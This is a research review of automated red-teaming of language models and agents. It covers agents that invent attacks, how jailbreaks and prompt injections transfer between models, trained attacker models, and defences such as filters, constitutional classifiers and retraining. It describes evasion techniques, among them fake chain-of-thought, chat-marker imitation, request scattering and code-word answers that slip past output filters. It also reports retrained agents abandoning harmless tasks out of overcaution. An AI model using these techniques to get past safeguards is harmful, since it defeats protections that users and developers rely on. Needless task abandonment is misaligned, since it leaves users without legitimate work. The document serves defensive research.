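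An agent that explains a result afterwards can always find an explanation that fits. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Agent Hacks Agents*, a study of attacks on programming agents. Before each attack, their research agent has to write down why the attack should work, under what condition, and what target behaviour would disprove the explanation. Another agent then reads the record of what the target did and marks the explanation as confirmed, refuted or undecided.

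An explanation joins the permanent collection only after at least three confirmations, and only if

(confirmations + 1) / (confirmations + refutations + 2) ≥ 0.6

An explanation with three confirmations and one refutation scores 4/6 ≈ 0.67, which is enough. With a second refutation, it scores 4/7 ≈ 0.57 and needs more evidence. Refuted explanations stay on file and steer the agent towards other ideas. JailbreakSkill, by contrast, keeps a new skill after a single success.

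The final collection had 117 explanations, with 574 confirmations and 85 refutations. Attacks built from these explanations succeeded on 47.0% of new cases with one attempt each, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method. When Mao and colleagues removed the requirement to say what would refute an explanation, the success rate fell by an average of 13.4 points. This is some of the best evidence that a research agent benefits from treating its diagnosis of a failure as a guess to be tested.

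A critic reviews the collection every ten rounds. In one setting, removing it lowered success during the search only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new cases by 17.8 points. Measuring only search success would therefore have missed most of the critic's benefit.

The system's lead over its rivals is less certain, because the rivals used a weaker model to write their attacks during the search. When Mao and colleagues ran their own system with that weaker model against one target, its lead disappeared on one of three tests and shrank to one point on another. On the third test, where attacks mostly fail, it still reached 33.9%, compared with 23.2% for the best rival.

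### Only recombination, or a lower bound?

Panfilov and colleagues report no fundamentally new algorithm, but they call the result a lower bound on what research agents can do and suggest that their set-up may have limited the agents. Each experiment was a complete attack run, whereas a human researcher tries half-formed ideas, looks at odd failures and builds intuition. The team expects that agents free to work this way could produce something new.

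Claudini's own evidence mostly fits the sceptical view that agents can only tune and combine what people have already invented, and so does work outside security. Li and colleagues collected the best solution for each pairing of model and task, and only three of the 252 counted as new approaches. Attack studies from October 2026 also support this view, though less clearly. In *ATTCK-R*, the designers had supplied six of the eight tactics that the system used most widely after a run. *RedDarwin* (2026) describes ten attack procedures that agents developed without a set starting point. Several changed the structure of the attack and not just its wording, but the agents could still draw on existing procedures and their results. Some of the ten worked reliably on several models but failed every time on another.

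The two readings are compatible. A lower bound reflects what agents have already done, so it holds whether or not they can do more. Panfilov and colleagues did not test the prediction that a freer set-up would lead to new ideas. They could test it by letting agents divide the same total computation among many small experiments.

Novelty may not matter much for testing a defence. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 image defences without any new technique. Panfilov and colleagues argue that a defence that fails against autoresearch has no credible claim to robustness, and they are right even if the agent only found better settings for an old attack.

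The claim that autoresearch can automate attacks tailored to a defence goes too far. The safeguard runs were tailored in this sense, but the agents never saw Meta SecAlign during development, so their 100% success rate against it shows that they built a better general search. They also didn't have to get around a hidden gradient, the problem that the agents of 2025 never solved. Running current agents on *AutoAdvExBench* would test more directly whether they can work out why an attack on an unfamiliar defence fails and then fix the attack.

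## Do attacks designed on one model work on other model families?

The agents in *Claudini* developed attack algorithms on small models, and the algorithms then worked on a model the agents had never seen. If attacks usually carried over like this, a red team could reuse its old attacks on each new model, and an outsider could practise on an open model before approaching a commercial one. Researchers call this transfer. How well it works depends largely on what moves from the old model to the new one:

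| What moves | What the attacker does on the new model |
|---|---|
| A finished input | Sends the same text or image again |
| A described strategy | Writes a new prompt that follows the description |
| A trained attacker | Has the attacking model write new prompts, without further training |
| A search algorithm | Runs a new search from the beginning |

On current evidence, search algorithms transfer best and finished inputs transfer least reliably, partly because a search algorithm adapts to each new model while a finished input is fixed. None of the studies below tested all four on the same models, so this ranking is approximate.

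### Which finished inputs carry over?

In 2023, text jailbreaks became known for transferring between models when Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, the gradient attack mentioned above. They searched for attack strings using open models, and some of the strings also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Later teams found that such strings often fail on other models, especially those with heavy safety training.

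In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict which inputs transfer between models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sent each prompt ten times to each of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A judge scored the roughly two million answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful they were.

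A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten answers. A prompt succeeds if at least one of the ten answers scores 0.5 or higher. A prompt that gets nine refusals and one fully harmful answer therefore succeeds, but its strength is only 0.1.

The other predictor is how similarly two models represent text. The team recorded each model's hidden states for 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt, meaning the prompts with the closest hidden states. Then they compared the two sets of neighbours:

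similarity = links present in both models / links present in either model

If two models share 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150 ≈ 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend directly on what the models refuse.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a random prompt that failed on the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The plotted values run from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Very similar models never had a low value, while less similar pairs varied widely. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

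An attack's strength may predict its success partly because some requests are mild enough that most models will answer them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this concern. It found that requests whose hidden states point less towards refusal are easier to jailbreak, whatever string the attacker adds. The string also matters, since those that transferred were mainly the ones that pushed the hidden states strongly away from refusal.

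Similar models might also share weaknesses for some other reason, such as common training data. To test this, Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly in three pairs of models from different families, by training one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests but not to harmful ones. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, which corresponds to sharing about 59 of 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained model, and new attacks developed on it, then worked better on the model it had imitated.

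This is good evidence that similarity helps cause transfer, but the new attacks' scores were low to begin with. For two of the three pairs, their average score on the imitated model stayed below about 0.25 even after the retraining. A stricter test would also train a copy to imitate a third model, to check that the improvement comes from resembling this particular target.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

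Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found almost no transfer of image attacks between models. They studied more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text. They used gradients to adjust an image until a model given it would answer harmful requests. The image always worked on the model they had attacked, but it had little or no effect on other models, even those built from the same language model or the same image-processing network. An image made for eight models at once worked on all eight and on none of the others.

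Attacks transferred partially only between near-copies, which are models that started from identical weights and then trained on overlapping data. An image made for one model raised the others' harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Training the attacked model further also weakened the effect. An image made to attack eight near-copies together worked almost perfectly on most of the near-copies left out of that attack.

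*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation for why some attacks fail on other models. Different language models represent the same words differently, so an attack that relies on one model's representations will fail on another unless the two models' representations are closely aligned. An adjusted image can act as this kind of attack on a vision-language model, because the model converts the image into vectors that go straight into its language model.

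The researchers tested the idea in both directions. Their attacks on the representations of image classifiers worked but didn't transfer, while their attacks on the inputs of vision-language models did transfer. So images are not safer in general, and Schaeffer and colleagues had stressed that they weren't ruling out transferable image attacks.

### Replaying attacks from a public competition

The best evidence on commercial models comes from a prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. The team reran 2,679 of the 8,648 successful attacks, unchanged,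 on all 13 models and two others.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

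Attacks that broke the most robust model also worked on many other models, while attacks that broke a weak model rarely worked on strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to overcome strong safety training, an attack must exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

The figures for Opus call for some caution because they are based on only 44 attacks, and attacks on Opus succeeded in just 13 of the 37 main scenarios. Those scenarios may have been easier to attack on every model. Comparing attacks on different models within the same scenario would show whether this explains the pattern. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, so some of the 44 may have come from people who already knew the approach worked elsewhere.

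Gemini 3 Pro is a cleaner test because it wasn't in the competition and nobody had tuned an attack to it. The reused attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is still a high rate for attacks written without access to the target. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. They could therefore now measure whether newer attacks transfer better.

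### Do strategies travel better than exact wording?

Libraries such as ASTRA's store attack strategies as written descriptions. The competition gives only indirect evidence of how well these strategies transfer between models, because the team reran finished attacks and then sorted them by strategy.

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to reduce the competitors' methods to 27 strategies. The three that transferred best succeeded about 30% of the time. One of them imitates the markers that separate parts of a conversation. The fake chain of thought, which GPT-Red also discovered, had the highest success rate in the original competition and transferred 27% of the time. The team suggests that it may transfer slightly less well because reasoning formats differ between models. If so, an attacker who knew the strategy could change the format to suit the new model instead of resending the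 same input.

The GPT, Claude and open-weight groups were all vulnerable to the fake chain of thought, although their other leading weaknesses differed. The best strategies varied much more between kinds of task than between model groups. Only one strategy appeared in more than one of the top-three lists for tool use, programming and computer use. Similarly, Hofer and colleagues found that reusable injections for office tasks never worked on travel bookings. Strategies may therefore transfer more easily between models than between kinds of task.

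The team also looked for attacks that worked widely with only small changes in wording. The largest group had 63 attacks, all written by one person, that told the agent it was in a simulated environment. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The figures show that a single template can work on many models, but they count only successes, so they don't show how often it failed.

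### Trained attackers

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a small Qwen model, called Slingshot, to persuade another AI agent to misuse its tools. Slingshot has no tools of its own and sends messages to a larger agent that can, for example, read private records or transfer money. A program checks whether the larger agent took the forbidden action.

Nellessen and Kachman trained Slingshot with reinforcement learning against Qwen 2.5 32B. The test had 41 new tasks, with 100 attempts at each. The table compares Slingshot with an untrained version of the same attacker. They tried up to two sets of instructions for the untrained version on each model, and the table gives the better result.

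| Target | Untrained attacker | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B (training target) | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 8B | 20.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The 56.0% on Gemini overstates how well the attack transferred, because the untrained attacker already reached 40.7%. Training added only 15.3 points on Gemini, compared with 65.3 on Qwen 2.5 32B. This is partly due to how the team chose the test tasks. They kept tasks on which the untrained attacker succeeded at most 6% of the time against the original target, mostly because that target refused. Gemini would do many of these tasks anyway.

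On the last three models, Slingshot did worse than the untrained attacker. It had learned to send short, forceful commands instead of persuading the agent, and GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku refused 99% or more of these attempts. Model family was also a poor predictor of Slingshot's success. It did far better on DeepSeek V3.1 than on Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger model from the same family as the one it was trained to attack.

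Nellessen and Kachman also suggest that training Meta SecAlign 8B against prompt injection may have weakened its other defences, because Slingshot succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Llama 3.1 8B, the model SecAlign is built on. This is possible, but SecAlign also complied with far more of the untrained attacker's requests, so it seems to have been more compliant in general rather than especially vulnerable to Slingshot. The test also left out SecAlign's separate channel for untrusted text, so it is weak evidence of how well the defence works when used as designed.

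In *One Model Transfer to All*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker called ArrAttack to rewrite harmful requests to get past added defences. They used a second model to predict whether a rewritten request would get past a defence. They trained this predictor on results from a single defence, then used it for others. In tests of six defences on three small models, ArrAttack improved on the best rival by an average of 69.52%. The researchers also report strong transfer to GPT-4 and Claude 3.

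The title overstates what the design supports. The "one model" is the predictor, and Li and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each of the three small models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. Vicuna and Guanaco were themselves built from Llama models. The tests on GPT-4 and Claude 3 are therefore more relevant evidence of transfer between families, though both models are now old.

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained attackers on versions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and had each attacker write one injection for each of 100 new goals. They then sent the same injections to nine other models. Success rates ranged from 0% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 to 91% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

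A target model's settings could matter as much as which model it is. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the three sets of injections succeeded between 28% and 45% of the time when the model reasoned briefly, and never when it reasoned more. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, more reasoning made the attacks more successful.

A low transfer rate is also weak evidence that a model is robust. In the team's main comparison, attackers trained on GPT-OSS-20B and its defended versions succeeded at most 6% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna. An attacker trained on Luna itself succeeded 36% of the time, so testing Luna only with transferred attacks would have missed most of the risk.

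### Search algorithms

Claudini's result on Meta SecAlign is the clearest success for this kind of transfer. The method for finding attacks transferred, but each attack required a new search on the target's own weights, and no single string had to work on two models.

Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol adapt the best Claudini attack to their own defence, Heads of Security, which reduces how much parts of the model attend to untrusted text. After 50 rounds of changes, they ran the adapted attack on the defended model, on the same model without a defence, and on a version trained with SecAlign's method.

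| Test | Computation for 50% success, Heads of Security | The other two versions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations | 2.2 to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| InjecAgent | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ operations | 0.85 to 0.95 × 10¹⁶ |

The algorithm transferred well, needing about a third as much computation on the versions it had not been adapted to. But all three versions come from the same base model, so this isn't evidence about other families. Given enough computation, the algorithm reached a 50% success rate on all three versions, but the amount it needed differed greatly, so a success rate alone can hide a difference in robustness.

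To reuse an attack algorithm on a commercial model, a red team also needs one that works without access to the model's weights. PAIR and TAP both work this way and can run on any chatbot, but their success still varies greatly from model to model.

### Is a robust model a better place to develop attacks?

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared adversarial examples made on ordinary image classifiers with examples made on classifiers trained to resist very small changes to their input. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, the examples from the slightly robust classifiers worked much better on other networks, even those with a very different design.

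The attackers trained by Shilov and colleagues allow a similar comparison for language models. One trained on GPT-OSS-20B without a defence, one on a version with SecAlign's training and one on a version with Heads of Security. These are the results on the four outside models where the attacks often worked, with medium reasoning where the model had such a setting:

| Tested on | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
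|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own target, during training | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 91% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 75% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 43% | 6% |

The attacker trained on the moderately robust version did best on all four. The undefended version was probably so easy to attack that an attacker could succeed with tricks that work on few other models. Heads of Security was harder to attack, so the attacker trained on it succeeded less often in training and had less to learn from. In another run, where the defended model reasoned more, the attacker succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts. It then did 3% to 10% worse against Heads of Security itself than the attacker trained on SecAlign.

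These results come from one run with each attacker, and the pattern did not hold when the two Gemini Flash-Lite models reasoned only briefly. In that setting, the SecAlign-trained attacker did worst of the three.

In the competition, the attacks that transferred best came from the most robust model, which seems to point to a different conclusion. The two findings are compatible, because a very robust model can be a useful filter even if it is a poor training target. Suppose people have written 100 attacks, of which 10 exploit a weakness common to many models and 90 exploit quirks of weak ones. If half of each kind succeed on a weak model, testing on it will select 5 common attacks and 45 quirky ones. If only the common kind succeed on a robust model, testing on it will select no quirky ones. The attacks that succeed on the robust model are therefore much more likely to transfer, although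 testing on it doesn't improve any of them.

Human competitors could develop their ideas on easier models and then try them on Opus, but an attacker trained only on a model like Opus would get almost no reward. A red team could instead train the attacker on a moderately robust model and keep the attacks that also work on a stronger one.

### What else could explain transfer?

Two models with different names may be very similar. Developers often train on overlapping collections of text, and some train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which researchers call distillation. Angell and colleagues found that distilling a model into a smaller one from the same family hardly changed how similar they were, probably because the two already had so much in common. Their main experiment shows that distillation can make models from different families more similar. If one company trains its model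 on the answers of another company's model, an attack that works on both may reveal little about language models in general.

Nellessen and Kachman suspect that shared safety data explains why Slingshot worked so well on DeepSeek V3.1. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most companies don't publish their training data.

When the same judge scores both models, its mistakes can make attacks appear to transfer when they don't. Suppose a judge passes 100 attacks on the first model, but 40 of them drew only vague answers. Of the 60 real successes, 30 also work on the second model. If the other 40 draw vague answers there too and the judge passes them again, the measured transfer rate is 70%, although the true rate is 50%. Angell and colleagues saw this problem in their early tests, where weaker judges counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Slingshot's results avoid it because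 a program checked the agent's actions.

Angell and colleagues counted the best of ten answers to each prompt, which also makes transfer look more common than it would be for someone who sends each prompt once.

### Predicting how vulnerable a new model will be

A developer may care less about whether one attack transfers than about how vulnerable a new model is overall. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* describes a way to estimate this from the model's resemblance to others. A program sends the same few prompts to every model and converts the answers into embeddings. The distance between two models, A and B, is

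D = √( average over prompts of ‖a − b‖² )

where a and b are the average embeddings of their answers to a prompt. The program uses these distances to place the models on a map, and predicts a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of the models near it. It needs only the models' answers, so it also works on commercial models.

The researchers tested the method on 79 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One task was to pick out the most vulnerable quarter of the models. With 50 prompts instead of the full set of 2,622, the method scored 0.94 on a measure where guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect method would score 1.

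The 0.94 comes mostly from testing the new model directly. It combines the map with the new model's own success rate on the 50 prompts, and with that many prompts, the combination gave the direct test 84% of the weight. Adding the map made the predictions only about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the direct test alone. The map helps more when there are very few prompts. With five, it scored 0.67 by itself, compared with 0.59 for the direct test, and combining the two made the predicted success rate about five points more accurate.

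Using a model's behaviour on five prompts, the combined method was also more accurate than predicting from other models by the same provider, which is consistent with Slingshot's uneven results on Qwen models. Harmless prompts worked about as well as typical harmful ones, so how a model generally answers seems to help predict its weaknesses.

The success rate of attacks on Gemma 3 4B ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across 100 different system prompts. A developer would therefore need to place each product on the map, not just each model, because products built on the same model can use different system prompts.

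The method also predicts success only for a fixed list of attacks. The attacker trained on GPT-5.6 Luna did six times as well as the best one transferred from another model, and a map built from fixed attacks would not have predicted that gap. Researchers could predict such gaps by also running adaptive attacks on some of the mapped models, though each attack would need far more than 50 prompts.

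## How are new attacks turned into better defences?

After a red team reports a working attack, developers can block that attack, train a filter on many variants of it, retrain the model, or limit what the system may do. These options differ in how well they protect against other attacks and in what legitimate users lose.

| Route | What it should stop | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|
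| Block the reported attack | The same technique | Harmless requests that resemble it |
| Train a filter on variants | Other attacks of the same kind | Some harmless requests on related topics |
| Retrain the model | Attacks similar to those in training | Tasks the model now refuses or abandons |
| Limit permissions | Any attack that needs a forbidden action | Tasks that need the same action |

### Blocking one reported attack

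Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a patch for a single attack. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a vulnerability. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. That figure applies only to the attack as reported, and the company gives none for altered versions.

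The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Anthropic says users gained little extra safety from the change. All eight other models the company tested could write the same exploit. It had also set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the attack got only requests within that margin past them.

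A developer can later reverse some of the disruption that safeguards cause users. In August 2026, an update to Fable 5's separate biology safeguards cut the number of times the system switched to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

### From one example to a thousand variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could stop a whole kind of jailbreak after seeing one example. Attackers had broken some new defences within hours of their release, so the team proposed watching for new attacks and reacting quickly. Their method has three steps:

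1. The developer spots a successful jailbreak after it has happened.
2. A language model summarises the strategy and applies it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts to write a variant.
3. The developer uses the variants, along with harmless queries, to update a filter on the model's inputs.

The team tried this with six strategies, including PAIR and ReNeLLM, and three protected models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. They tested the updated filters on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions of those attacks. For example, they tested a filter updated using one set of ciphers on a different cipher.

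Of five ways to update the defence, training the filter model further worked best. With one example per strategy, it reduced attack success by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions. Much of this improvement came from training on variants of the examples. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the team trained the filter only on copies of the original examples, compared with 1.3% when it used the full set of variants. Filters that searched for fixed text patterns did well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones.

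The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless queries. But the team measured this on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that also supplied the harmless training examples. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may partly explain the small increase, so the filter could refuse more harmless queries from other sources.

The altered attacks were also static, meaning that nobody searched for a way past the updated filter. Nasr and colleagues later did this kind of search against 12 other defences. Peng and colleagues recommend rapid response mainly for misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer then has time to react. Rapid response offers little protection if a single answer can cause serious harm.

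### Training a filter on invented attacks

A developer can also generate attacks before anyone reports one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content that a filter should allow or block. The list might allow an explanation of household chemicals and forbid help with obtaining restricted ones. The team at Anthropic then makes the training data as follows:

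1. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any answers that turned out to be refusals.
3. A program translates and paraphrases the examples, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes.
4. A model reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks, some of them spread over several messages.

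The team trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, and added harmless examples to limit wrongful refusals. The output classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer midway. To cover a new danger, the team can edit the list and generate new data. But the attacks build on known techniques, so the data may miss new techniques.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype in the first public test, with rewards of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

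A more practical version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic. The extra refusals amount to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to rule out chance.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version to the public for a week. It resisted all 339 participants for five days, but four then got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company paid the four a total of $55,000. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader showed them when an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could update them in normal use.

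### What the successful attacks changed

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble it. They could also get the model to answer in code words, which appeared harmless when an output classifier checked the answer without the question.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the question. This took more compute, so they added a lightweight first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe on hidden states the protected model has already computed, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

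The table compares four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
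| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%, down from 23.7%.

It is less certain that the last change improved robustness. If the final system were only as robust as the two-stage one, there would still be about a 50% chance that testers would find at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. Even at the first system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The questions, rewards and protected models also varied between tests.

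Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the published 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05% for the final system. Compared with the team's own rebuilt version of the older design, the drop is only about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Still, the final system refuses only one query in 2,000, and some of those queries may have been harmful.

Determined attackers can still get past such filters. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though it took substantial effort and automated tools. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search mentioned earlier, also gets past Anthropic's filters.

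### Does it help to name the method of attack?

Constitutional classifiers learn mainly which content to block. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) studied whether a detector does better if it is also given information about how attackers work. They collected 1,364 conversations, with about three attack prompts each, by having 48 students attack a small Italian and English model. They labelled every conversation by hand, using seven families of attack: impersonation, claims of special privileges, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals and data poisoning.

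They report that GPT-5 detected attacks better when its instructions included this taxonomy. This is plausible, because a user who approaches a harmful goal in small steps may never send an openly harmful message. A detector given a description of the method could detect the steering earlier.

The evidence is narrow, however. Most of the conversations were in Italian, all were with one weak model, and the team had refined its taxonomy using the same conversations. Every conversation was an attack, so the collection can't be used to measure how many harmless conversations a detector would wrongly flag.

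### When a bigger collection gives a weaker defence

A team can also retrain the model on the attacks it has found, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. Mądry's training method for image models generated fresh attacks for every batch, but language-model teams often train on a fixed collection of attacks gathered beforehand. Intuitively, a larger collection should produce a better defence.

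*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3 4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working prompt injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the two attackers produced almost the same number, 1,783 and 1,671.

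The team trained copies of each model on each collection, then tested them with three attacks that weren't in the training data, including TAP and the search used by Nasr and colleagues. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks on 40 test tasks. In imitation training, the model copies recorded examples of good behaviour.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
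|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on the larger set of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests than agents trained on the smaller set. This doesn't show that training made an agent worse than no training.

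Most of the evidence comes from the first row, where attackers hijacked 19 tasks out of 40 instead of 11. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The other rows differ by only one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. It is safer to conclude only that two thirds more attacks brought no clear improvement on Qwen. The training method mattered more there than the collection of attacks. With PISmith's attacks, switching from reinforcement learning to imitation cut the share of tasks hijacked from 47.5% to 12.5%.

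### How many different attacks are there in 1,000?

He and colleagues suspect that the larger collection contained mostly similar attacks, since trained attackers often settle on one trick. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording or by the randomness of the text. RL-Hammer's creators had already found that the tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

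The team therefore compares attacks by method:

1. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and amounts.
2. A program turns each description into an embedding, *x*.
3. The program looks for 32 basic methods, *d*₁ to *d*₃₂, that can be combined to approximate every description: *x* ≈ *γ*₁*d*₁ + … + *γ*₃₂*d*₃₂. It keeps most of the weights *γ* at or near zero, so each attack uses only a few methods.
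4. For a new attack, the program picks the methods with the largest weights, and a language model grades how fully they explain it. The team converts the grade to a score from 0 to 1.

The procedure measures how much of a new attack the earlier ones already explain. A score near 1 means the attack is an old method described in new words, and a score near 0 means it is a new method. The procedure doesn't strictly count distinct attacks, because the researchers chose the number 32 in advance.

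A simpler example with counts shows why this matters. Suppose a tool collects 1,000 working injections, all worded differently:

| Method | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Claims that the user's task is finished | 900 |
| Poses as a step in the agent's workflow | 80 |
| Imitates the output of a trusted tool | 15 |
| Claims to come from an administrator | 5 |

By wording there are 1,000 attacks, but by method there are four. Even four overstates the variety, because one method dominates. Ecologists have a measure for the same problem with species, the effective number of kinds:

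1 / (0.9² + 0.08² + 0.015² + 0.005²) ≈ 1.2

The collection is therefore hardly more varied than one with a single method. If training uses 2,000 random draws from it, about 1,800 will show the first method and only about 10 the last.

Keeping at most 20 attacks of each kind would leave 60 attacks and raise the effective number to 3.4. Training on this smaller collection might well produce a better defence. But it would still contain only four kinds of attack, and a real attacker may use a fifth.

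He and colleagues addressed this by giving their own attacker an extra reward of success × (1 − score). This resembles the novelty reward described for trained attackers, but it compares methods instead of wording. They then tested how well each collection explained an unseen type of injection. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at a score of about 0.20, while their own attacker's reached about 0.60.

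Agents trained on the new collection were the most robust in all four settings, with worst-case rates between 2.5% and 20.0%. This collection was also the largest of the three on both models, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The three attackers also differed in how they sampled attacks, and nobody has checked the grading model against human labels. The unseen injections used to measure variety were also one of the three tests of robustness. A cleaner experiment would compare training on one collection with training on the same collection after removing some of its repeats.

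### What retraining costs

An agent that learns to be too cautious may abandon its user's task whenever it reads something suspicious. In these experiments, Llama completed 40.2% of harmless tasks before training and between 15.5% and 29.9% after training on the RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks. Qwen's rate fell from 61.9% to between 49.5% and 60.8%.

He and colleagues think that one cause, in reinforcement learning, is that the agent gets one pass-or-fail reward for the whole task. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up gets zero, the same as an agent that obeys the attacker. Their own training therefore also scores each token:

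score = log( *p*(token | told to ignore the injection) / *p*(token | told to obey it) )

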